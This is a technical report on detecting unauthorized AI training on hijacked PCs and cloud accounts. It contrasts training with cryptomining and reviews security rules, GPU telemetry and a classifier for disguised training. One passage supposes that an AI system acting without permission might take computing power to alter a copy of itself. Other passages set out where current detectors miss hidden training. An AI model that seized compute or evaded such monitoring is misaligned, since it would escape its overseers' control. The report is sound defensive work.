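# Detecting unauthorized AI training on hijacked home computers and cloud accounts

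## How training and mining use a stolen graphics card

Cryptojacking means using someone else's computer without permission to earn cryptocurrency. An intruder installs a program on a home PC or in a company's cloud account. The program does calculations that a currency network pays for, while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented machines. The practice is more than a decade old and still growing. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* puts the growth at 20% in 2025, but Kaspersky sells protection against cryptojacking, so the figure calls for some caution.

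A graphics card that mines cryptocurrency can also train an AI model. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running a finished model to get answers, without changing its parameters. Thieves already steal inference through LLMjacking, in which they use stolen credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* covered the practice in November 2026. Whether anyone could detect stolen training depends on how it differs from mining, starting with what the machine does from one second to the next.

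### One training step

Training a language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, may take thousands or millions of steps, and each step needs the result of the one before it. A step starts with a batch of text cut into word fragments called tokens. In the forward pass, the card runs the batch through the model's layers in order, mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, and predicts each next token. It then compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were. In the backward pass, the card works through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which is how much, and in which direction, a small change to that parameter would move the loss. Finally, the optimizer update adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

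The graphics card does nearly all of the computation in training. The usual rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and four for the backward pass, so our one-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token. A home card that sustains 30 trillion useful operations a second would process 5,000 tokens a second. At that rate, training the model from scratch on 20 billion tokens would take 46 days, while adapting an existing model of the same size with 10 million tokens would take about half an hour. A single hijacked PC is therefore adequate for modifying an existing model, provided that the model fits on the card, but is poorly suited to training one from scratch.

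The other parts of the machine have much less to do. The main processor prepares batches and passes them to the graphics card. At 5,000 tokens a second, the disk supplies only some tens of kilobytes of text per second, but it writes a large amount of data whenever the program saves a checkpoint, the copy from which it can resume after an interruption. A checkpoint for a billion-parameter model is about 12 GB, including the optimizer's records. A machine training alone needs the network only to fetch the model and the data and to send out the result.

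When several machines train one shared model, they have to synchronize by exchanging gradients or parameter changes to keep their copies consistent. A billion gradients at two bytes each take up 2 GB. A home connection of 100 megabits a second needs 160 seconds to send them, and the ordinary method requires this at every training step.

### One mining cycle

Mining is simpler than training. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The mining program usually connects to a pool, a server that divides the work among many miners and shares out the earnings. The pool sends a job containing a summary of the next block of transactions and a target. The program adds a counter value to the summary, computes the hash and checks whether the result is below the target. It almost never is, so the program changes the counter and tries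 again. When a hash falls below the target, the program reports the counter value to the pool and continues.

The messages in both directions are tiny and far fewer than the hashes computed. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* describes repeated outbound connections from a compromised cloud machine to one hostname, consistent with fetching work and submitting results. Once in place, the program barely uses the disk.

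Each hash a miner computes is independent of earlier ones, so someone can switch the miner off in mid-calculation and lose only a fraction of a second's work. Ten thousand miners in one pool don't need to communicate with each other. A training run carries gigabytes of state from step to step, and an interruption loses all the work since the last checkpoint. Mining also earns a little money for each accepted result, while a half-trained model may be worth nothing.

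Different coins are mined on different chips. Until September 2022, the main coin for graphics cards was Ethereum. Each Ethereum hash required 64 reads of 128 bytes each from a table that had grown to about 5 GB, so a card's mining speed depended mostly on how fast it could read its own memory. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum stopped rewarding miners, and people who lock up coins as a deposit took over adding blocks. Owners of mining cards could switch to smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin, but their rewards were far too small to support all the hardware that Ethereum mining had paid for, and many owners switched off their cards or put them up for sale.

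Cryptojackers had less to lose, because many of them were already mining Monero. Since 2019 Monero has used a hash function called RandomX, which runs short random programs that suit an ordinary main processor but suit a graphics card badly. Monero also hides who pays whom. The open-source program XMRig can mine it on almost any device with a processor, and was used in both of the best-described recent cases below. The graphics card in a cryptojacked computer may therefore be idle. Training of any size would have to use the card, so heavy use while nobody is playing a game already looks different from the most common kind of mining today.

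### How much fits on a home card

A graphics card has its own memory, called VRAM, and for training this is usually the first limit that matters. In ordinary mixed-precision training, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes up:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy, to which the optimizer applies its small changes
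- 8 bytes for two running averages that the common Adam optimizer keeps

The total is 16 bytes per parameter, so a billion parameters need 16 GB, not counting activations. These are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. Their size depends on the batch and can reach several gigabytes. A program can save memory by discarding most of them and recomputing them when needed, but this takes roughly a third more arithmetic.

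The monthly survey by Steam, Valve's shop for PC games, is the closest thing to a census of home graphics cards. *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the shares for November 2026. The last column here is the VRAM divided by 16 bytes.

| VRAM | Share of surveyed PCs | Largest model, with no room left for activations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.01% | 0.5 billion parameters |
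| 12 GB | 20.81% | 0.75 billion |
| 16 GB | 17.07% | 1 billion |
| 24 GB | 2.32% | 1.5 billion |

These shares are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. The 8 GB share rose by 8 percentage points in one month, and the 16 GB share fell by 9. Gamers do not replace a tenth of all their cards in a month, least of all with ones that have less memory, so IT之家's explanation that a new generation of cards is spreading quickly is unlikely. In July the same survey had put 16 GB narrowly in first place, with 25.90%, and HotHardware suspected a quirk in the counting because the most common card was still a 12 GB model two generations old. Valve has admitted one such fault, that its software misreported VRAM on some cards, in patch notes quoted in PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings* (2026).

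*En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026), from the Turkish hardware site DonanımHaber, lists the ten most common graphics cards in November, with the RTX 5070 and the RTX 3060 at the top. The standard versions of both have 12 GB of memory. Only two of the ten, the RTX 5060 Ti and the RTX 4060 Ti, come in a 16 GB version. A typical gaming PC therefore probably has 8 or 12 GB, and PCs whose owners don't play games will mostly have less. A typical hijacked home computer can't do full training of even a one-billion-parameter model on its own.

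Training only a small set of added parameters avoids much of this memory use. The program freezes the original model, inserts a few small new tables between or beside its layers, and trains only those. Frozen parameters need no stored gradients, precise copies or running averages, so each takes 2 bytes instead of 16. If the additions amount to 1% of the model, a billion-parameter model takes 2 GB for the frozen part and 0.16 GB for the new part. A 7-billion-parameter model needs about 15 GB, or under 5 GB if the program also stores the frozen part at 4 bits per parameter, which could fit on an 8 GB card. The method saves less arithmetic than memory, about a third of the operations, because the backward pass still has to go through the frozen layers.

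Mining needs less memory than most training, and the amount is more predictable. RandomX uses a little over 2 GB of ordinary system memory, plus 2 MB of processor cache per thread, and no VRAM. The tables for Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin are stored in VRAM and grow on a fixed schedule, reaching somewhat over 4 GB and nearly 6 GB respectively in late 2026. Memory use alone would not distinguish a Ravencoin miner from a run that trains added parameters on a 7-billion-parameter model, though it would distinguish either from an idle desktop.

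### Pooling many weak machines

A model too big for one graphics card can be split across many. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposes using volunteers' PCs to train models that only rich laboratories could otherwise afford. The proposal is for a network of between a thousand and a million home computers, each with a single card with 2 to 12 GB of memory, where 5 to 20% of the computers fail at least once a day. Existing methods for shared training were poorly suited to these conditions. Methods that keep a full copy of the model on every machine are limited by each card's memory and often need connections of hundreds of megabytes a second. Training also stops if a machine drops out when the model's layers are divided among machines.

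Learning@home divides the model into many small sub-networks called experts and distributes them over the participating machines. Each input passes through only a few experts, and if one fails to respond, the system averages the outputs of the others. A participant's graphics card handles forward and backward requests. For a forward request, it only computes and returns an expert's output. For a backward request, it returns gradients and updates the expert's parameters. Between backward requests, the card does the same work it would do for inference, so observing the machine briefly is an unreliable way to tell whether it is training.

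In tests on four graphics cards with artificial delays between them, the system kept nearly the same throughput (training done per unit of time) as delays approached 200 milliseconds. Rented machines in the eastern and western United States and western Europe gave similar results. A small language model still learned when requests were delayed by an average of one second and one in ten failed. None of the tests used thousands of home computers, and the models were very small even by 2020 standards.

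In the paper's statement on broader impact, Ryabinin and Gusev warned that if someone hacks a machine, "the attacker can use its compute unnoticed by the machine owner", much as networks of infected computers already mined cryptocurrency. They added that hackers could also take over legitimate volunteer projects. An intruder who can install a miner could install a training program the same way, but the paper offers no measurements to show that the owner wouldn't notice. Its experiments saturated at 100 to 200 megabits a second, about the whole of a good home connection, and a household might well notice if its video calls kept freezing. The traffic problem has since eased. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that low-communication training, where machines synchronize only after many local steps, cuts traffic by up to a factor of 500.

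### Whose machine, and who is using it

An infected home computer gives an intruder one consumer graphics card and a modest internet connection. It has no professional administrator, but its owner sits next to it, pays for its power and switches it off at night. With a stolen cloud account, the intruder can often rent new machines in the victim's name, including some with data-centre cards that have 80 GB of VRAM or more. At 16 bytes per parameter, an 80 GB card has room for 5 billion parameters before activations, and the links between rented machines are fast. The victim can't hear the fans of a rented machine, but the provider meters every hour of use and eventually bills somebody for it.

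The operator could be a criminal or an AI system acting without permission. A criminal will mostly want money, and mining earns it within days on almost any processor, using free software. Training makes money only if somebody wants the resulting model, and existing open models are free to download. Criminals might still train, for example to adapt an open model for fraud without leaving a trail at a company that rents out hardware. An AI system that obtained computing power on its own initiative might have other reasons to train, such as altering a copy of itself, and would have no lawful account to use. The card performs the same operations whether a criminal or an AI system is training the model, but the likely scale of the run and the appropriate response to finding it differ.

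There are many documented cases of mining on stolen hardware but few of unauthorized training. Attackers have mined even on equipment meant for AI work. Microsoft (2026) described intruders who got into exposed AI infrastructure through Kestra, a workflow automation tool, and installed the mining program XMRig. Attackers who do use stolen AI capacity for AI tend to run models rather than train them. For example, the security company Sysdig (2026) observed an attacker using exposed models to steer a hacking tool.

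In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the operators of an attack tool mistook the decoy for a live model and sent it their full instructions for scanning for targets, breaking in, stealing databases and passwords, and installing mining programs. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request included about 74 software tools. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, described an agent designed to carry out a full attack without human intervention.

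A day later, the decoy received a second request from a different address, containing a disguised script for downloading XMRig. The script was apparently written for servers that handle home security cameras. Such a device can mine a little Monero but would be useless for training a model. The honeypot ran neither the instructions nor the script, so the case is evidence of what the operators wanted, but not that the tool works. They wanted to install miners, and the published account doesn't mention training, although an operator could replace the instruction to install a miner with a different one. The AI model was meant to follow criminals' orders using a stranger's computing power, not to act for itself.

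The short list of training cases does not prove that training on stolen machines is rare. Defenders have had years to learn the names of mining programs and the addresses of pools, so they are better at spotting mining. They could easily record an unexplained load on a graphics card as suspected mining, or record no cause at all.

### Detection rates, and two separate questions

A detector's detection rate is the share of real cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags every computer has a perfect detection rate.

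A detector's usefulness also depends on how rare the real cases are. If 100 of a million home computers are secretly training a model, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will catch 99 of them, but it will also flag 9,999 machines that are not, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be right. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. A laboratory test on a few hundred workloads is too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that good would most likely produce no false alarms in the test, but a detector with ten times that false-positive rate would usually produce none either.

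Which cases count as innocent depends on whether a detector is meant to find all training or only unauthorized training. A detector for all training must not confuse it with a game, a video render or a chatbot running locally. A detector for unauthorized training must also distinguish an intruder from a student adapting a model on her own PC or a volunteer in a project like Learning@home, though all three may be running identical steps on identical cards. Flagging the student is correct if the goal is to find all training, but it is a false positive if the goal is to find unauthorized training.

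If a home computer's owner knows nothing about machine learning, detecting training on its graphics card is nearly enough to establish that the use is unauthorized. The same is true of mining in a company's cloud account, since few companies mine there on purpose. But a firm that develops AI routinely trains models in its cloud account, so detecting training there tells the security team almost nothing about whether it is authorized. They need to know who started the job, with which credentials and with whose approval, and readings from the card don't include that information.

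## Programs and files that security software can recognize

Security software on the computer can record some of what the graphics card's readings leave out, such as which program is running, which account started it and what files it has written. Antivirus software checks files and running programs and blocks those it recognizes as harmful. Many companies add endpoint detection tools, which log events on every laptop and server so that a security team can search the logs with rules. Vendors have spent years adapting both kinds of software to detect cryptocurrency miners.

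### How security software finds miners

Antivirus software's oldest method is to compute a hash of a file and look it up among the hashes of known malicious files. A match is close to proof that the file is malicious, but changing one byte produces a different hash, so the software also searches for stretches of code characteristic of known malware. This works well against cryptocurrency miners because attackers seldom write their own. Norton's *Protection against the Coinminer malware* explains that they use commonly available mining software. A vendor that has analysed a handful of these programs can therefore recognize many attacks.

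Rules can also search a program's command line, the text that starts it and sets its options. *Potential Crypto Mining Activity* (Roth, 2021) is one such rule, written in Sigma, a shared format for detection rules. It flags Windows programs whose command line contains any of a short list of strings. One is `stratum+tcp`, which begins many mining pool addresses. Another is `--donate-level=0`, which sets XMRig to donate none of its mining time to its developers. A third, `-o pool.`, can specify a miner's pool, but it can also name a compiler's output file, so the rule excludes some compiler commands. Roth rates a match as high severity and notes that intentional mining and some software build tools can cause false positives.

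XMRig can read the same options from a configuration file, in which case the command line may show nothing unusual. Rules that look for known files can catch some of these cases. Linux can use a service file to start a program automatically, and Elastic's *Suspicious Mining Process Creation Event* describes a rule for known mining service files, such as `moneroocean_miner.service`.

All of these rules depend on names and settings that an attacker can change. Behavior rules depend on them less because they combine several signs. Datadog's *Cryptomining attack chain detected* looks for combinations of these four signs: a program started with mining options, a connection to a known pool, a scheduled task that restarts the program after a reboot, and changes to processor settings that speed up mining. Datadog now directs customers to this rule as more reliable than an older one that checked only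 command lines.

Microsoft also lists cryptomining software among its potentially unwanted applications, a category for programs that aren't malware but that a customer may want to keep out. Since September 2021, this listing has applied only to companies, so an ordinary miner on a home PC may pass this check. Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, still blocks miners that it identifies as part of an attack.

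### Recognizing mining from the processor's counters

Some cryptojackers leave no mining program on the disk. They start a legitimate Windows program and replace its code in memory with a miner, so the list of running programs shows only a familiar name. Microsoft's *Hardware-based threat defense against increasingly complex cryptojackers* (2022) reports that in late July 2022, Defender was detecting miners that misused legitimate system programs, most often Notepad, on more than 200,000 devices a day.

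Intel's Threat Detection Technology (TDT) detects cryptocurrency mining by the calculations it performs rather than by its files. A computer's main processor has built-in counters for low-level events, such as completed instructions and failed searches for data in its fast memory. Mining repeats the same mathematical operations, which leave a recognizable pattern in the counters. A machine-learning model compares the readings with patterns of known mining activity and sends a signal to Microsoft Defender. The model can run on the small graphics unit built into many Intel processors to avoid slowing the computer down.

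Defender then weighs the signal alongside other evidence. In Microsoft's example, a cryptojacker called Mehcrypt arrived as an archive containing a disguised script. The script set itself to run whenever the computer started, contacted the attacker's server and injected mining code into Notepad. Processor use jumped, and Defender blocked Notepad because the counter pattern coincided with code being injected into a system program.

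According to Microsoft, the cryptojacking detector has been available since 2021 on Intel Core processors from the sixth generation (introduced around 2015) onward. It is on by default when Defender Antivirus is running. It doesn't support server processors or Windows Server, which rules out most rented cloud machines, and it isn't available on home computers with AMD processors. Microsoft's article gives device counts but no false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless programs the detector flags.

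TDT would probably miss training on a graphics card, which leaves the main processor little to do. Intel describes the detector as one for mining on the main processor, and its model has learned the patterns of mining. Even mining is hard to detect from the main processor when it runs on a graphics card. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) cites an experiment by Pott and colleagues in which processor counters identified mining on the main processor with 96% accuracy but were not enough to find it on a graphics card.

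Tanana built a small detector for that second case, using each program's load on the card and memory use. It found 8 of 10 XMRig configurations and wrongly flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark called PassMark. The two configurations it missed kept varying their load. With so few samples, the results are compatible with a detection rate from 44% to 97% and a false-positive rate from under 1% to 72%. The miners were ordinary programs with settings taken from security websites, not live malware, and none of the legitimate programs was a training job.

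### The files that a training job needs

A cryptocurrency miner is a small program. Arch Linux's *xmrig 6.26.0-2* (2026) lists XMRig at 1.4 MB to download and 4.4 MB installed. Mining on an NVIDIA card requires an extra plugin, but no training data or saved progress.

Training usually starts with a numerical library such as PyTorch, which supplies the operations of the forward and backward passes. The version for NVIDIA cards takes up 1.4 GB installed, according to Arch Linux's *python-pytorch-cuda 2.15.0-3* (2026). It depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general calculations on its cards. The full CUDA toolkit takes up another 5.2 GB, according to Arch Linux's *cuda 13.4.2-1* (2026), but much of it is for programmers and isn't needed for training. In *Pytorch install is that large?*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user measured an ordinary installation with the parts of CUDA it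 needed at about 5 GB, which is more than a thousand times the size of XMRig.

The model and its data take up additional disk space. Training the one-billion-parameter model discussed earlier from scratch on 20 billion tokens requires 40 GB of tokenized text, at two bytes per token. This text is usually split into files called shards, for example 200 shards of 200 MB. Each checkpoint takes 12 GB, and a well-designed program keeps the previous one until it has finished writing the next. Adapting an existing model on 10 million tokens, by training added parameters equal to 1% of its size, takes far less space.

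| On the disk | Miner | Adapting the model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.4 MB | 5 GB | 5 GB |
| Existing model | none | 2 GB | none |
| Training text | none | 0.02 GB | 40 GB |
| Two checkpoints | none | 0.24 GB | 24 GB |
| Total | 4.4 MB | about 7.3 GB | 69 GB |

A program could stay below these totals by fetching the shards one at a time and deleting each after use. The software could also be made smaller. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) measured how much of several machine-learning containers (packages that hold a program and the software it depends on) was unnecessary for the task. The highest share was 80%, in a container for adapting a language model with PyTorch. After unneeded files were removed, the containers still held single library files of 200 to 1,200 MB.

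A training job also repeatedly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, to disk. If it saved the full model every hour for the 46 days in our example, it would write about 13 TB in files of nearly identical size. Mining software doesn't need to do this, and neither does a chatbot running locally, because inference doesn't change the model. Checkpoints are therefore the best evidence of training among the files in the table.

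### Why a larger footprint may raise no alarm

Antivirus software looks for files that are known to be harmful or that behave harmfully. PyTorch fits neither description, and the software doesn't flag programs for being large. A big PC game can take up more than 100 GB, so neither total in the table would stand out on a gaming computer.

Many harmless programs use the same libraries. Arch Linux lists 78 packages that require or can use CUDA, including Blender, for 3D graphics, and Ollama, for running language models at home. The 21 packages listed for PyTorch include Whisper, which transcribes speech. An antivirus vendor that blocked these libraries would break its customers' programs. Blocking cryptocurrency miners is an easier decision, since few people run them and most companies don't want them.

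An intruder could avoid PyTorch by using a small custom training program, but a rare program that occupies the graphics card for days gives an analyst more reason to investigate than a standard library would. Microsoft also checks the reputation of downloaded programs and warns users about software it doesn't know. These warnings don't block the software, and an intruder who already controls the computer may not trigger them.

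Security software is more likely to flag the break-in than the training. In the Mehcrypt case, the disguised script, the automatic restart, the contact with the attacker's server and the code inserted into Notepad would all have looked suspicious whatever the final program did. If the attacker had delivered a training program the same way, only the counter pattern would have been missing. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and installs standard software leaves much less of this evidence.

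### When a training library is out of place

Whether a library is suspicious depends on who uses the computer. PyTorch is ordinary on a data scientist's workstation but worth investigating on a receptionist's laptop, although a transcription program may have installed it there. An investigator would want to know which installer wrote the files, whether the owner was using the computer at the time, which program loads the library, and whether that program keeps writing checkpoints.

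If 2% of a million home computers have a training library for innocent reasons, and 100 have one because of an intruder, an alarm based on the library alone would be right about once in 200 times. The alarm could also require an installation that the owner can't account for and hours of overnight work on the graphics card. If these conditions excluded 98% of the innocent computers and 20% of the hijacked ones, there would be 400 false alarms and 80 real cases, so one alarm in six would be right. Nobody has published measurements of these figures, so the calculation only illustrates how much context could help.

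Companies can apply such conditions more easily than households. A company can keep a list of approved software for each department and compare an employee's laptop with those of colleagues. At home, usually only the owner knows what should be on the computer, and the owner may never have heard of PyTorch. An antivirus program could ask "Did you install this?", but the question is useful only if it names something the owner would recognize.

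### Public rules for unauthorized training

A search in late 2026 found no public detection rule aimed at unauthorized training. The search covered Microsoft's software categories, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, published rules from Splunk, Elastic, Datadog and Palo Alto Networks, and Detection.FYI, a site that collects rules in Sigma and other formats. Because the search was by topic and not every rule was read, it could have missed one. Security companies also keep rules they don't publish.

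MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, defines compute hijacking in its catalogue entry *Resource Hijacking* (2024) as using someone else's systems for "resource-intensive tasks", which would include training. But all 14 examples in the entry are cryptomining, and five of them name XMRig. MITRE's *Multi-Platform Behavioral Detection for Compute Hijacking* (2025) recommends looking for sustained heavy processing, particularly by programs that start through scheduled tasks. A training job might fit that description, but much of the remaining advice concerns high use of the main processor and connections to mining pools, neither of which training needs.

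Splunk, which sells software for searching security logs, has the rules that come closest to detecting unauthorized training on ordinary computers. Splunk's *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution* flags programs such as Ollama, along with any command line containing "transformers", the name of a library used for both inference and training. The rule is meant to find employees running AI software without their company's approval. It could also catch an intruder's training script, but only if the command that starts the script contains a word the rule looks for. Splunk ships the rule switched off and intends it for analysts who are already searching, so a match creates no alert by itself. The listed false positives include legitimate fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) and unrelated programs with names like "janimation", which contains the name of an AI program called Jan.

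Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* rule searches for new model files by their file extensions. Most of the extensions on its list are for formats used to share and run finished models, and the list omits those that PyTorch users commonly give their checkpoints. The rule could therefore detect an existing model that an intruder downloads to adapt, but miss the checkpoints saved during training. It is off by default, and its listed false positives include model training by authorized staff.

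Other vendors' AI rules address different crimes. Datadog watches for a Python program that loads a PyTorch model and soon after opens a command shell, a sign of malicious code hidden in the model file. Many of the AI rules in Elastic's *Prebuilt detection rules reference* cover misuse of models hosted by Amazon, and Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* covers unusual access to a company's own training data.

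Microsoft's categories have no entry for AI training, but its general criteria could still apply. Microsoft classes software as unwanted if it installs without consent or hides that it is running, whatever it computes. An analyst could therefore justify blocking an unauthorized training program under these criteria, but somebody would first have to notice the program and submit it. Researchers have had some success in recognizing the training itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses only the graphics card's own readings.

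## Memory, utilization, power and temperature readings from the card

An NVIDIA graphics card measures its own power draw, temperature and memory use, and programs can read these measurements through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari based their classifier on nine such readings, taken once a second. Every NVIDIA card since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides all nine without special setup, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the card. More detailed measurements exist, but one proposed monitoring tool that Rahman and Tajdari cite adds 1,200 to 5,300% to a job's running time. A one-hour job would take at least 13 hours, which makes the tool impractical to leave running on a home computer.

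### What the nine readings measure

The nine readings are:

- GPU utilization, the percentage of a short sample period in which the card was running any calculation at all
- memory utilization, the percentage of that period in which the card was reading or writing its memory
- memory used, the amount of VRAM that programs have reserved
- power draw, in watts
- the temperature of the chip
- the clock speed of the processor cores
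- the clock speed of the memory
- the data that the card sends to the rest of the computer
- the data that it receives from the rest of the computer

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilization and memory utilization as percentages of time, not of capacity. A card that runs one small calculation without a break therefore shows 100% GPU utilization, even if most of its cores are idle. Memory utilization, despite its name, does not measure how full the memory is. A chatbot waiting for a question can occupy 7 of a card's 8 GB while memory utilization stays at zero.

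GPU utilization reveals little about what a card is doing. Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, recorded two programs running on an L40S, a data-centre card with a power limit of 350 watts. One multiplied large tables of numbers and the other repeatedly read the card's memory. Both showed about 100% GPU utilization, but the first drew 349 watts and the second only 237, because it spent much of its time waiting for data.

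The readings are also slow compared with a training step. Utilization is sampled over a period of between a sixth of a second and a full second, depending on the card. Each power reading is an average over one second, so, as *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) points out, power readings can't resolve short phases of work, however often a program asks for them. A home card that trains the one-billion-parameter model from earlier at 5,000 tokens a second finishes a batch of 4,000 tokens in 0.8 seconds, so the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update are all averaged into a single power reading. The change to the parameters, which defines training, is therefore not directly visible, and a detector has to work from slower side effects.

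Readings taken at the same moment may reflect the card's activity at different times. NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* includes a short log of a card starting a job. Power jumps from 69 to 270 watts between two lines, while GPU utilization still shows 10%. Utilization reaches 75% on the next line and 99% two lines after that. Temperature lags further. On the L40S, the table-multiplying program took about two minutes to heat the chip to a steady 66°C. Because temperature changes slowly, a warm chip is evidence of work done in the last minute or two, even if the card is idle when the reading is taken.

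### What each kind of work does to the readings

The table shows the typical pattern for one card in a home computer. The pattern is inferred partly from how the programs work and partly from the measurements described below, and individual programs differ.

| Reading | Training | Chatbot | Mining | Game | 3D rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | high, with short dips | high during answers, otherwise zero | high and steady | changes with the scene | high, with gaps between images |
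| Memory utilization | medium to high | high while writing an answer | high for most graphics-card coins | changes with the scene | varies |
| Memory used | settles after the first steps | steady once the model has loaded | nearly constant | changes as areas load | changes between scenes |
| Power and temperature | long plateau | bursts | long plateau | uneven | plateau for each image |
| Core and memory clocks | high, reduced at the power limit | rise and fall with use | nearly constant | high but variable | high |
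| Data to and from the rest of the computer | little, except at the start and at checkpoints | little after loading | almost none | bursts as areas load | bursts between images |

Of the five, mining on a graphics card gives the steadiest readings because the card repeats one short calculation that consists mostly of reading memory. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a speed of 32 million hashes a second for Ethereum's mining algorithm on a GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming card from 2017. Each hash takes 64 reads of 128 bytes, so the card reads about 262 GB every second for as long as the miner runs.

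Tanana compared XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner, with other programs on a home computer with a 12 GB card. Three configurations of XMRig kept the card busy 92% of the time on average. The standard deviation of utilization was below 3.1 percentage points for XMRig and at least 4.7 for Blender and the game *Elden Ring*. XMRig also filled at least 96% of the card's memory, far more than the 4 to 6 GB tables that Ethereum Classic and Ravencoin require. Some mining algorithms give each of many parallel calculations its own working memory, so a miner can use whatever the card has. Memory use is therefore less predictable for mining in general than for those two coins.

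Training resembles mining more than gaming. The card repeats the same step for hours, the memory fills during the first steps and then stays nearly level, and power settles on a plateau. Training differs from mining mainly in its interruptions. The card may wait briefly for the next batch, pause training to test the model on text it hasn't trained on, or stop while the program writes a checkpoint. Some of these interruptions are rare. If a program saves a checkpoint every hour and the card waits ten seconds for the disk, a random 30-second sample of readings has about a 1% chance of including any part of the pause.

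When one person asks a chatbot occasional questions, the card's readings show short bursts with long gaps, which are easy to tell from training. But if a program feeds a language model thousands of documents overnight, the readings stay high without gaps and can look much like those from a training run.

### Why no single threshold is enough

The simplest detector, an alarm that sounds when one reading passes a fixed value, can't reliably distinguish training from inference by power draw. Training needs about three times as much computation per token, which Rahman and Tajdari treat as a physical constraint that no disguise can remove, but NVML doesn't report how many tokens the card has processed. A card that answers questions at full speed for an hour can use as much electricity as one that trains for an hour, while processing about three times as many tokens. A fixed number of watts would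 also mean different things on different hardware, since a laptop can't reach a level that is modest for a data-centre card.

A more refined threshold would use arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from the card's memory. It is high in training, because the card reads a table of parameters once and uses it for thousands of tokens. It is low when a chatbot writes an answer, because the card must read the whole model again for each token. To check how well this measure separates training from other uses, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations, including image recognition and language models of several sizes, on one H100 NVL, a data-centre card.

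Of the 286 inference configurations, 101 (35.3%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range for training, so an alarm based on that range would have falsely flagged them. Intensity alone therefore can't distinguish training from ordinary AI use. Language models processing a long prompt with 32-bit numbers were a close match for training because they also use each parameter for many tokens at once. The 35.3% figure can't be applied to home computers, because none of the configurations was a game or a cryptocurrency miner.

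Combining many readings into one score helps, but applying a single threshold to that score is still less accurate than using a set of conditions. Rahman and Tajdari compared several statistical methods on the same data. Logistic regression, which adds the measurements with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold, was right 89.8% of the time. Their best method was right 98.2% of the time, making less than a fifth as many mistakes. The meaning of one reading depends on the others. For example, steady power points to something different when memory use is also rising.

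### Rahman and Tajdari's classifier

The classifier was trained on 1,404 runs, about 117 hours of card time, across nine models of NVIDIA card. Three of the models were consumer cards: the RTX 4050 Laptop, the RTX 5080 and the RTX 5090. The 5090s were in rented cloud machines, so only a laptop and a desktop resembled the home computers this report covers.

| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
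| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific calculation | 65 |
| Cryptomining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle card | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters, and 42 of them trained only a small set of added parameters, the method best suited to home cards. The workloads did not include games. This hardly matters for a study about data centres, but a game is the most likely reason for a home graphics card to be under heavy load.

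The software cuts each run into overlapping 30-second windows and computes 166 numbers from the readings in each. Most are simple statistics, such as the average, spread and extremes of each reading. Others measure whether power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, whether memory use is growing, and how much power the card draws for a given utilization.

A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, then classifies the window by vote. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on the 166 numbers, such as whether average power exceeds a certain value. Rahman and Tajdari used 400 trees, each built from a different random sample of the data.

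The version intended for use has two stages. The first forest uses all the numbers to classify the work as machine learning or not. If it is machine learning, a second forest classifies it as training or inference. The second forest uses only how the readings vary over time, not the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. This stops it from learning that a particular wattage means training, which might not be true of other cards.

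A random forest classifier using 30-second windows was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of the windows of AI training (its detection rate, or recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari got these figures by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the runs, fitting the classifier to the rest and testing it on the fifth set aside. They kept all windows from the same run together so that the classifier could not score well by recognizing a run it had been fitted to.

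The study presents these as results for undisguised work, but they come from 1,396 runs, and the collection has that many only if the disguised runs are counted. On undisguised runs alone, Rahman and Tajdari report no errors when the classifier had learned from all nine card models. If both figures hold, learning to catch disguised training may cause many of the false alarms, because a classifier that has to accept many odd patterns as training will accept some innocent ones too.

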